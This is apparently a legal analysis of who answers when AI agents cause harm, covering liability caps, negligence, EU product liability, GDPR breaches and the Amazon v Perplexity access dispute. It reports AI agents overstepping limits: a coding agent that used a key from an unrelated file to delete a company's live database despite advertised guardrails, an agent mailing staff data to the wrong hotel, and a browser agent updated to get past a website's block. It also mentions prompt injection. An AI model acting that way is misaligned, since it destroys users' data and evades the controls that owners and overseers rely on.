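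Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, within limits. In 2025 California's Supreme Court held in New England Country Foods v VanLaw that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Anthropic's terms choose California law for most customers and state no exception for wilful harm, so the ruling could affect those terms, but not for ordinary accidents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that contracts between businesses and vendors do not bind consumers or regulators. It expects courts to look closely at disclaimers from a company that designed or controlled the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

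### Negligence and purely financial loss

A company can also sue for negligence, even if it has no contract with the defendant. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, everyone in California is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves.

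The industry has few settled practices, so it is hard to say what ordinary care requires of an agent provider. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once standards are established.

Even a careless vendor may owe nothing in negligence, because American courts often reject claims for purely financial loss under the economic loss rule. The rule prevents endless claims from a single accident and holds businesses to the contracts they made. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, for example, local businesses sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

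A deleted database is a difficult case because courts disagree about whether data is property. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that data was not "tangible property" under an insurance policy, but in 2007 New York's highest court allowed a claim for the wrongful taking of electronic records. A claim over a deleted database might proceed if the court saw the deletion as damage to property, but the economic loss rule would probably bar it if the court saw only the cost of rebuilding information. The vendor's contract could also limit the claim, since the Cursor, Anthropic and Railway terms all apply their liability limits to negligence.

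### Is software a product in the United States?

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, sometimes without proving carelessness. American law traditionally applied it to tangible goods, so it was unclear whether it covered software.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a similar theory, according to PYMNTS.

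Courts seem increasingly willing to treat AI software as a product, but this does little to help a company that has lost data. The Character.AI case involved a death, and the economic loss rule applies to product liability as well as negligence.

Congress could settle whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow claims against developers in federal court.

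A court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its tool. The case shows that a vendor can be directly liable for decisions made with its software, but the claims rest on employment discrimination law, which does not cover damage such as a deleted database.

### The EU's new product liability law

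*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026; the original text had "9 December".

Under the directive, the agent provider is the manufacturer and is liable for a defective agent even if the provider was not careless. A model supplied over the internet can count as a component, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs to perform its functions. The model developer is therefore also liable if the model made the agent defective, unless the provider's design or instructions caused the defect. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company.

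A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, how it works with other products, and its ability to keep learning after release. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective, so a user could not win just by showing that a newer model resists prompt injection better.

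Under the directive, a company's liability does not fall because a third party contributed to the damage, so an agent provider could not reduce its payment by blaming the person who planted the text. The user would still have to show that the agent was defective. The provider could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

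Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- **Safety rules and obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.
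- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Courts must also protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

A contract cannot limit these rights, so a cap like Cursor's would not apply to an injured consumer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it as part of a commercial activity.

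### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

Suppose an agent damages a freelance photographer's laptop and erases its contents. The photographer could claim for their family photos, and for the laptop if they also used it privately. They could not claim for their clients' pictures or for a contact list they used for both work and private life. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have covered the contact list, because it excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes.

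Even if PocketOS were European and lost its database next year, it would have no claim under the directive, because it is a company and used the data for business. The user in the flight case would have no claim either, because a bad ticket doesn't damage property or data. If an agent leaks data without destroying it, the victim has to rely on other laws, mainly those on data protection.

The old rules continue to apply to products first placed on the market before 9 December 2026, but providers update agents constantly, and a "substantial modification" could bring an older agent under the new rules. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's original performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk. Giving an old agent a new model might meet this test, but courts have not yet decided this.

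### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's justice ministry published a draft only on 23 October. The consultation ended on 12 November, and the government had not submitted a bill as of Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

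If a country is late in turning a directive into national law, claimants generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with it where they can, and claimants may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay, but both options are less useful than a direct claim against the company.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped businesses such as PocketOS. It would have made it easier for both people and companies to get evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault, though national law would still have decided which losses they could recover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that EU lawmakers were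 divided in October 2026 over bringing AI liability rules back.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

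The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban on this defence "narrow but targeted". The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case rejected a similar defence. AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation or remove the economic loss rule or a contractual cap.

The ban also applies to users. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that Railway and Cursor shared the blame.

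A vendor's choice of law may prevent California's AB 316 from applying to some disputes. Cursor's terms apply Texas law to both contract and negligence claims, and send disputes to courts in two Texas counties. A court would have to decide whether that choice of law overrides AB 316.

### Whom could PocketOS blame?

PocketOS got its data back, so any claim would mainly cover roughly three days of disruption, staff time and compensation for its customers. Neither PocketOS nor its suppliers have published the contracts that applied. Cursor's current terms name SpaceXAI as an affiliate, so they may differ from those in force in April. The table therefore shows arguments the four parties could make, not findings of fault.

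| Party | What others could blame it for | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | It left a powerful key where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere | Railway's process did not make clear how much power the key had |
| Cursor, the agent provider | Its agent used a key from an unrelated file, and its advertised guardrails failed | The customer supplied the access and accepted the risks of the agent's output |
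| Anthropic, the model developer | Its model guessed instead of checking | Cursor built the tools and controlled what the model could do |
| Railway, the cloud host | An old programming route deleted data immediately | The request carried a valid key, and customers should keep their own backups |

The case against Railway is probably the strongest on the facts. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Railway employee, Sarah Bedell, as saying that a "rogue customer AI" had used an old route that lacked the delay Railway applied elsewhere. So Railway had already recognised the danger and built a safeguard, but had not extended it to this route. The later repair of the route would help PocketOS less, because American courts generally do not accept such repairs as proof of negligence.

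PocketOS has a separate argument against Railway, based on its slow response. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours without a definite answer about recovery. Bedell said much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone else was already handling the request. Even if Railway was not to blame for the deletion, faster support might have reduced the disruption.

AB 316 would probably not stop Railway from blaming the "rogue" agent, since Railway did not develop, modify or use it. Railway could also cite its enterprise terms, if they applied. These terms require customers to keep backups and state that Railway should not be the only place where they store data. Railway offers daily backups kept for six days and monthly backups kept for 89, according to its *Backups* page, but copies inside Railway would not have helped Crane that Saturday because the deletion had made them unavailable.

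PocketOS's best argument against Cursor is breach of warranty. In its business agreement, Cursor promises that the service works substantially as documented, and Crane quoted documentation that advertised protection against destructive actions. He would still have to show that this protection should have covered the command. A fraud claim could avoid the economic loss rule in many states, but he would generally have to prove that Cursor knew its statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

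The claim against Anthropic looks weakest. If Cursor supplied the model, PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic for this use. PocketOS's losses were also mostly financial. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.6 could take destructive actions, which helps establish that the danger was foreseeable. But a developer can foresee a danger without being careless, especially if it disclosed the danger to the company building the agent.

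Suppose a California jury valued the loss at $100,000 and assigned 50% of the fault to PocketOS, 30% to Railway, 15% to Cursor and 5% to Anthropic. Railway's share would be $30,000. If PocketOS had paid Railway $300 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees would reduce that to $3,600, and the exclusion of lost data and business could reduce it further. Under Texas law, PocketOS would recover nothing for negligence if its own share of the fault were more than 50%.

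### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should usually fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the next accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm. American judges use a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

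B < P × L

For example, if a customer has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100,000 to an accidental deletion, the expected loss is $100 a year. Suppose delayed deletion costs the cloud host $2 a year per customer, while creating and maintaining a narrow key costs the customer $50 in staff time. Both precautions pass the test, but the host's is much cheaper.

Several parties could have prevented the PocketOS loss, and the value of each party's precautions depends on what the others do. If delayed deletion already prevents 90% of the $100 expected loss in the example, only $10 remains. A narrow key that costs $50 would then not be worth buying just to prevent that remaining loss, although it might still be worthwhile because it also protects against data theft.

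Making the host pay for everything would also give customers less reason to be careful. Chandler describes a developer, Alexey Grigorev, whose Claude Code agent deleted the live database of his online course business, DataTalks.Club. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours after Grigorev upgraded his support plan. He then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent. He evidently thought he could prevent a repeat himself.

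Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts most responsibility on the agent provider and the user, because the model only proposes an action, the provider's software can refuse to carry it out, and the user chose to rely on the whole system. This is a reasonable argument for holding providers responsible for tool calls, but it is less convincing for users, who cannot refuse an action they never see. By the same logic, the cloud host also bears some responsibility, because it could have refused or delayed the deletion.

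The best version of the cheapest-preventer rule therefore divides the loss according to what each party controlled. A host should pay if it made deletion irreversible without a clear warning, and a provider should pay if its guardrails did not work as advertised. A deployer should bear the losses that an ordinary outside backup would have prevented. Legal fees are higher when the loss is divided than when one party is blamed, and for small losses they could easily exceed the compensation.

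Vendors are justified in limiting their liability to some extent, because a $20 subscription cannot include insurance for a million-dollar database and customers know best what their data is worth. But these reasons don't justify making customers pay for hidden defects. PocketOS could have bought another backup, but it had no obvious way to know that one of Railway's deletion routes lacked the delay used on Railway's website.

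Some disputes could be simpler when the same group owns both the agent's provider and the model's developer. Cursor, for example, now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI business also develops models. When Cursor's agent runs on one of those models, the provider and the developer have less reason to blame each other, because the same group pays either way.

### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance is the most likely source of money for a company in PocketOS's position. Policies often cover the cost of restoring data and some lost income. But some pay for lost income only after a security breach, and an insurer could argue that an agent using a valid key did not breach anything. A policy that also covers accidental system failures would fit better. Many policies have a waiting period of several hours before they pay for lost income, which could exclude a short outage.

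General liability insurance is less useful because standard American policies cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and typically state that electronic data is not tangible property. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI drafted by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for some professional and management liability policies.

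A software company such as PocketOS may also have professional liability insurance, which can pay when customers sue over a failed service. An AI exclusion could remove that protection when an agent caused the failure. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for legal claims against companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected.

Even with insurance, the party at fault may not bear the loss. An insurer that pays a deployer can usually take over the deployer's claim against a vendor, but the same contractual limits apply. If the vendor's contract caps liability at $3,600, the deployer's insurer bears the rest and may recover it through higher premiums.

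## Who answers for personal data that an agent discloses?

In the EU and the UK, responsibility for personal data that an agent discloses depends mainly on who decided why and how to use the data. Even a simple task usually involves several companies, and their duties differ.

### Where the data goes

Suppose the user in the flight case is travelling with a friend, Ana, and asks the agent to book both seats. The agent searches the user's mailbox for Ana's date of birth and finds it in an old message in which she also mentions a knee operation and says she needs help boarding. It then opens a folder of scanned documents to get her passport number. If the agent works by looking at the screen, it also captures whatever else is open, such as a bank balance.

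The model usually runs on a company's servers, so the agent's software sends this material there. It normally sends the whole message, including the part about the operation. Some agents, such as Perplexity's browser Comet, also send screenshots.

The airline receives both travellers' details and the request for help with boarding. If the user has connected a calendar, the company that runs it receives the itinerary. The agent may save a note that Ana needs assistance, for use on future trips. The agent provider, the calendar company and the airline also keep logs, each for as long as its policy allows.

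*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk. An organisation needs them to reconstruct what an agent did, but if one model serves many tasks, its logs collect personal details from all of them, including those of people unrelated to any of the tasks. The guide also gives an example of how an agent could collect less data. To find out whether an employee is invited to an event, it could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole guest list.

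### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in similar form, gives most duties to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, even if it is named as a processor in the contract.

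An agent is neither a controller nor a processor, because it is not a legal person. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) made this point in a January 2026 report on agents, and added in the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations may still try to blame an agent for errors.

| Agent | Likely controller | Likely processors |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's shopping agent | The agent provider for the data it handles, and the airline for the booking | Companies the provider hires, such as a cloud host |
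| An employer's office agent | The employer | The agent provider, and often a model developer working for it |
| A coding agent with access to customer records | The business whose customers they are | The agent provider, and any software company that runs the system for the business |

Providers of consumer AI services generally accept the role of controller in their European privacy policies. For business products, they usually sign contracts as processors.

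The AEPD recommends asking what each company's role would be if a person did the office agent's work. If the agent fetches an employee's bill from a car rental firm, the employer and the rental firm are separate controllers, as they would be if a secretary asked for it. A translation service that receives personal data from the agent is a processor. A website that only supplies opening hours and cannot link the request to a user has no role under the GDPR.

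A coding agent can add its provider to the companies that handle personal data. PocketOS, for example, held booking records for car rental firms. Under the GDPR, the rental firms would be the controllers and PocketOS their processor. If PocketOS's coding agent could send those records to the agent's provider, PocketOS would need the rental firms' permission to use that provider. A small software company could easily overlook this when it connects an agent to a live database.

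Employees can cause a similar problem by connecting their own agents to a work mailbox. The employer is still the controller of its customers' data, but it has no contract with the agent provider and may not know that the agent exists.

### People who never agreed

The GDPR does not apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. The user who books a holiday with Ana is almost certainly exempt, as they would be if they typed in her details themselves. But the exemption is narrow. The EU's Court of Justice refused it in 2003 to a church volunteer who published details about her colleagues on an open website, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera filmed the street. A user whose agent posted Ana's passport number on a public page might lose it too.

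The exemption does not protect the agent provider. According to the regulation's preamble, companies that supply the means for household use must still comply. Any complaint Ana has is therefore probably against the provider.

The provider does not always need Ana's consent. It can rely on a "legitimate interest" if her interests do not outweigh its reasons for using the data. That seems plausible for a date of birth that she sent so that someone could book her a ticket. Using information about her knee operation is harder to justify, because health data has stricter rules. These often require explicit consent, which the user cannot give for her. No authority seems to have settled what a provider should do about health details that turn up in someone else's mailbox.

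Organisations that get a person's data from someone else must also normally tell that person. The ICO calls failing to do this "invisible processing". The law makes an exception where telling people would take disproportionate effort, which may cover many passing mentions. But Ana can hardly ask a company to delete her data if she doesn't know the company has it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it warned that people who write to someone with an AI agent probably do not know about the agent. Several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but have now promised not to. The DPC is firm that such training breaks the GDPR,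 but its statement does not settle when an agent may read a person's message just to do a task such as booking them a seat.

### When an agent sends data to the wrong place

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to email a colleague's passport details to a hotel. The agent attaches a spreadsheet with the details of all 40 staff and sends it to another hotel with a similar name. As the data controller, the employer has to deal with the breach, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction planted by an outsider.

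Under the GDPR, the employer should:

1. Limit the harm by cutting off the agent's access, keeping the logs and asking the hotel to delete the file.
2. Record the breach, even if it seems minor.
3. Report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
4. Tell the 40 employees without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

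If the hotel is trustworthy and confirms that it deleted the file unopened, the employer may not need to take the last two steps. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

A processor has no 72-hour deadline but must tell the controller without undue delay, which matters for agents because the evidence is often on the provider's servers. The employer's 72 hours start only when the employer is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, but slow detection may itself be a sign of poor security. Even Anthropic took months to find its model's false tip to the police.

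Accidentally destroying or losing personal data also counts as a breach. Under European law, PocketOS would therefore have had to tell the rental firms promptly that their booking records were gone, even though no outsider had seen them.

The GDPR requires "appropriate" rather than perfect security. For agents, this starts with limiting access. The ICO says organisations should not let an agent see information just because it might be useful later, and compares this rule to least privilege. An organisation must also assess the risks before using an agent in a way that is likely to put people at high risk.

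The maximum fine for poor security or a missed notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the basic principles, which include confidentiality, it is €20 million or 4%. The UK limits are £8.7 million and £17.5 million, with the same percentages. Authorities can also fine processors. The ICO first did so in March 2025, when it fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million after hackers stole the personal data of 79,404 people.

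The 40 employees could also claim compensation, including for distress. The employer would have to prove that its security was appropriate. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely because someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. If a court applied the same rule to agents, the employer could not escape liability just by showing that the agent had not followed a clear instruction.

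Claimants still have to show that they suffered damage. In another 2024 case, a German electronics shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse was not enough if the recipient had not read them. English law may be slightly more generous. In 2025 the Court of Appeal let police officers pursue claims over pension statements posted to old addresses. They did not have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, but their fears had to be well founded.

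If the agent provider shares the blame, the employer can try to recover part of the compensation from it. The cap in their contract may limit how much the employer recovers, but it does not limit how much the employees can claim.

### What the authorities have said and done

The ICO holds that existing law already covers agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). The ICO's January report also puts some responsibility on suppliers. It says they must ensure that an agent is suitable before selling it, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to manage its risks. But the ICO's *Next steps* says not to treat that report as guidance.

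The ICO is preparing more formal rules. On 8 October 2026 it published a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The call covers six themes, including security, transparency and accountability, and will inform a statutory code that the ICO must take into account in enforcement, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The ICO asks how companies keep one session's data out of another, whether they can detect changes to their logs, and how they identify each agent, according to Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026). A company that cannot answer these questions will struggle to establish within 72 hours whose data it has lost.

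Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide on AI agents on 18 February 2026. According to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, it was the first from an EU authority to cover agents in such detail. The guide recommends a minimum standard, the Rule of 2, under which an agent that reads uncontrolled material and can reach sensitive information should not act without human supervision. The rule is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers any automatic action, not only sending data out. The AEPD also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or consent to new uses of data on its user's behalf.

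Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents fundamentally challenge rules based on consent and fixed purposes. This is a real problem for a general-purpose assistant, because its provider cannot easily say in advance what data it will need. It is much less of a problem in the case of the misdirected spreadsheet, where the purpose was clear and the agent sent the details of 39 more people than that purpose required.

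So far, regulators have mostly pressed companies to change their plans. Besides the Irish commitments on training, the ICO obtained changes or promises from ten large AI developers, mainly about how they explain their use of personal data in training and how people can exercise their rights. It also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026). No authority appears to have fined anyone yet over a disclosure by an AI agent. The Irish regulator expects more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026).

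### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so responsibility depends on the data, the company and the state. Every state requires companies to notify people of certain breaches, but usually only for listed types of data, such as Social Security numbers. California has required notice within 30 days since January 2026. Californians can also claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, if a larger business's poor security exposes such data.

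Financial-privacy law may not cover every provider whose agent handles financial data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect customers' information and restricts how they share it. The act also applies to some companies that are not banks, so it might cover a provider whose agent manages accounts or pays bills, but it may not cover one whose general assistant reads a bank statement in the user's mailbox.

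When a bank gives customer data to another company, the Act's limits on reuse generally apply to that company. They do not apply in the same way when a customer gives an agent the login, because the bank has not shared the data. A 2024 federal rule would have restricted what outside companies could do with bank data that customers let them collect, but in October 2025 a court stopped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a provider that breaks its own privacy promises.

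### Source code and trade secrets

Most source code is not personal data, so a company whose agent leaks it usually doesn't have to notify a privacy authority. The breach rules apply if the code contains customer records that a developer copied in for testing.

In both the EU and the United States, code can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The owner can normally send it to an agent provider that has agreed to keep it confidential without losing that protection. Using an employee's personal account is riskier because its terms may let the provider train on the code. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of AI chatbots after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT.

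Publication is much worse, because a company can rarely enforce secrecy against someone who innocently finds its code on a public page, although some courts have protected secrets that were online only briefly. Copyright still covers the code as written, but a competitor can use the methods the code reveals. In the 2025 attack on the Nx coding tools, the attackers later used stolen keys to make thousands of private code repositories public.

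A company should check the provider's contract terms on training, storage and confidentiality, and whether the liability cap also applies to leaks. Even a good contract gives the company a legal claim only after a secret has leaked. Access controls can prevent the leak, for example by limiting the agent to one repository and blocking it from publishing anything. A company can also keep its most valuable algorithm where no agent can open it, but its developers then have to maintain that code without an agent's help.

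## May a website shut out a customer's agent?

A company can keep its own agent away from valuable files, but a website has less control over the agents its customers use. Amazon has tried hardest to keep them out. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, the AI company behind the Comet browser, under anti-hacking law, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Amazon. Amazon can still block agents by technical means and enforce its terms of service, and it now relies on both.

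### Amazon's terms and Perplexity's browser

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon to Perplexity's chief executive, dates it to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This risked making returns difficult. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store unless the two companies reached a deal.

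Comet, a web browser released in 2025, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's own Amazon account. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, but Comet's user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request, identified it as Google's browser, Chrome. Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers based on that code send a similar label, so the label alone is weak evidence that Comet was disguising itself.

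Amazon has better evidence from that August. Amazon says it asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October it sent a letter giving Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and it sued on 4 November.

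### From the injunction to the amended complaint

Amazon sued under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The computer's owner can also sue if the loss is at least $5,000, even if it has no contract with the intruder.

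On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the case is decided. It barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store, as Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reported. Chesney thought the question was close but saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

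The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled it, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

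The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon now relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misinforming the appeals court about what its own servers do. The ruling depended on that point, so a proven misstatement could matter a great deal. The trial court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

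### Who "accesses" Amazon?

The Ninth Circuit's answer depended on how Comet works:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant clicks the button, and the user's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

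Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court took "access" to mean gaining entry to a computer system, and on this description only the user's browser gains entry to Amazon's.

Amazon also argued that Perplexity used the Assistant as its own tool to get in. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to an arsonist who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. The court disagreed. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges considered the customer to be the person using that tool.

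This part of the court's reasoning is weaker than the account of the data flow. The fact that the Assistant isn't a person doesn't settle whose tool it is, because a tool can have two users. The customer may type one sentence, after which Perplexity's servers determine every click. The court's best argument is that the customer starts the task, on their own computer and in their own account.

### Power Ventures and the fear of criminal shoppers

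Amazon relied heavily on Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power switched to new addresses and carried on. The court held that Power had broken the CFAA, because the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

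The Power and Comet cases both involved a warning letter, then a block, then a way round the block, and the customers were willing throughout. But the law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the 2016 court concentrated on whether Power had authorisation and assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. The judges in the Perplexity case examined that assumption and found that it did not hold for Comet. They compared the Assistant with the browser extension in Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither involved its developer's servers contacting the website.

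The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA "could expose users themselves to criminal liability", as quoted by the law firm WSGR. If Perplexity accessed Amazon illegally each time a customer used Comet to shop there, the customer might be helping to commit a crime. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge anyone for an ordinary purchase. Still, on Amazon's theory, a retailer's letter to a software company could make ordinary shopping an offence, and the shopper might never have seen the letter. The CFAA is a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case.

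California's law is broader because it also covers someone who causes the access, so Amazon could argue that Perplexity's instructions cause each request. But the court held that the two claims succeed or fail together.

### What the court left open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, based on the evidence so far.

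An agent with a different design may therefore get a different result. OpenAI's Operator used a browser on OpenAI's computers, so a site's owner could argue that OpenAI was accessing the site directly. WSGR advises providers to avoid such direct connections. This advice is sensible, but it implies that liability under the CFAA may depend on where a browser runs, which makes little difference to the shop or the customer.

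Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow its decisions. In 2024 a jury in Delaware found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by getting another company to collect fares from Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict in 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a $5,000 loss, not because Booking had used another company.

Websites can also bring other legal claims. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but later won on breach of contract and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. WSGR also lists trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, and tortious interference, which could cover persuading customers to break their agreements. A trespass claim looks weak in California, whose Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted emails were not a trespass unless they harmed the computer system.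 An agent that loads pages at about the speed of a shopper would rarely cause such harm.

An interference claim looks more promising for Amazon. Perplexity has known since at least 2025 that Amazon's terms forbid undisclosed agents, and it offers customers a product that breaks those terms.

### The user as the one who acts

If the agent is a tool, as it is in contract law on automated purchases, its actions count as the user's. This gives Perplexity a defence, at least under the CFAA, but creates a risk for the customer. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

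In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers. An anti-hacking claim under the CFAA seems unlikely to succeed, because customers have permission to use their own accounts. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the CFAA just by using permitted access for an improper purpose. A contract claim is more plausible, because account holders have agreed to Amazon's conditions. But Amazon would struggle to show that one agent's purchase cost it much, and few retailers want to sue their customers.

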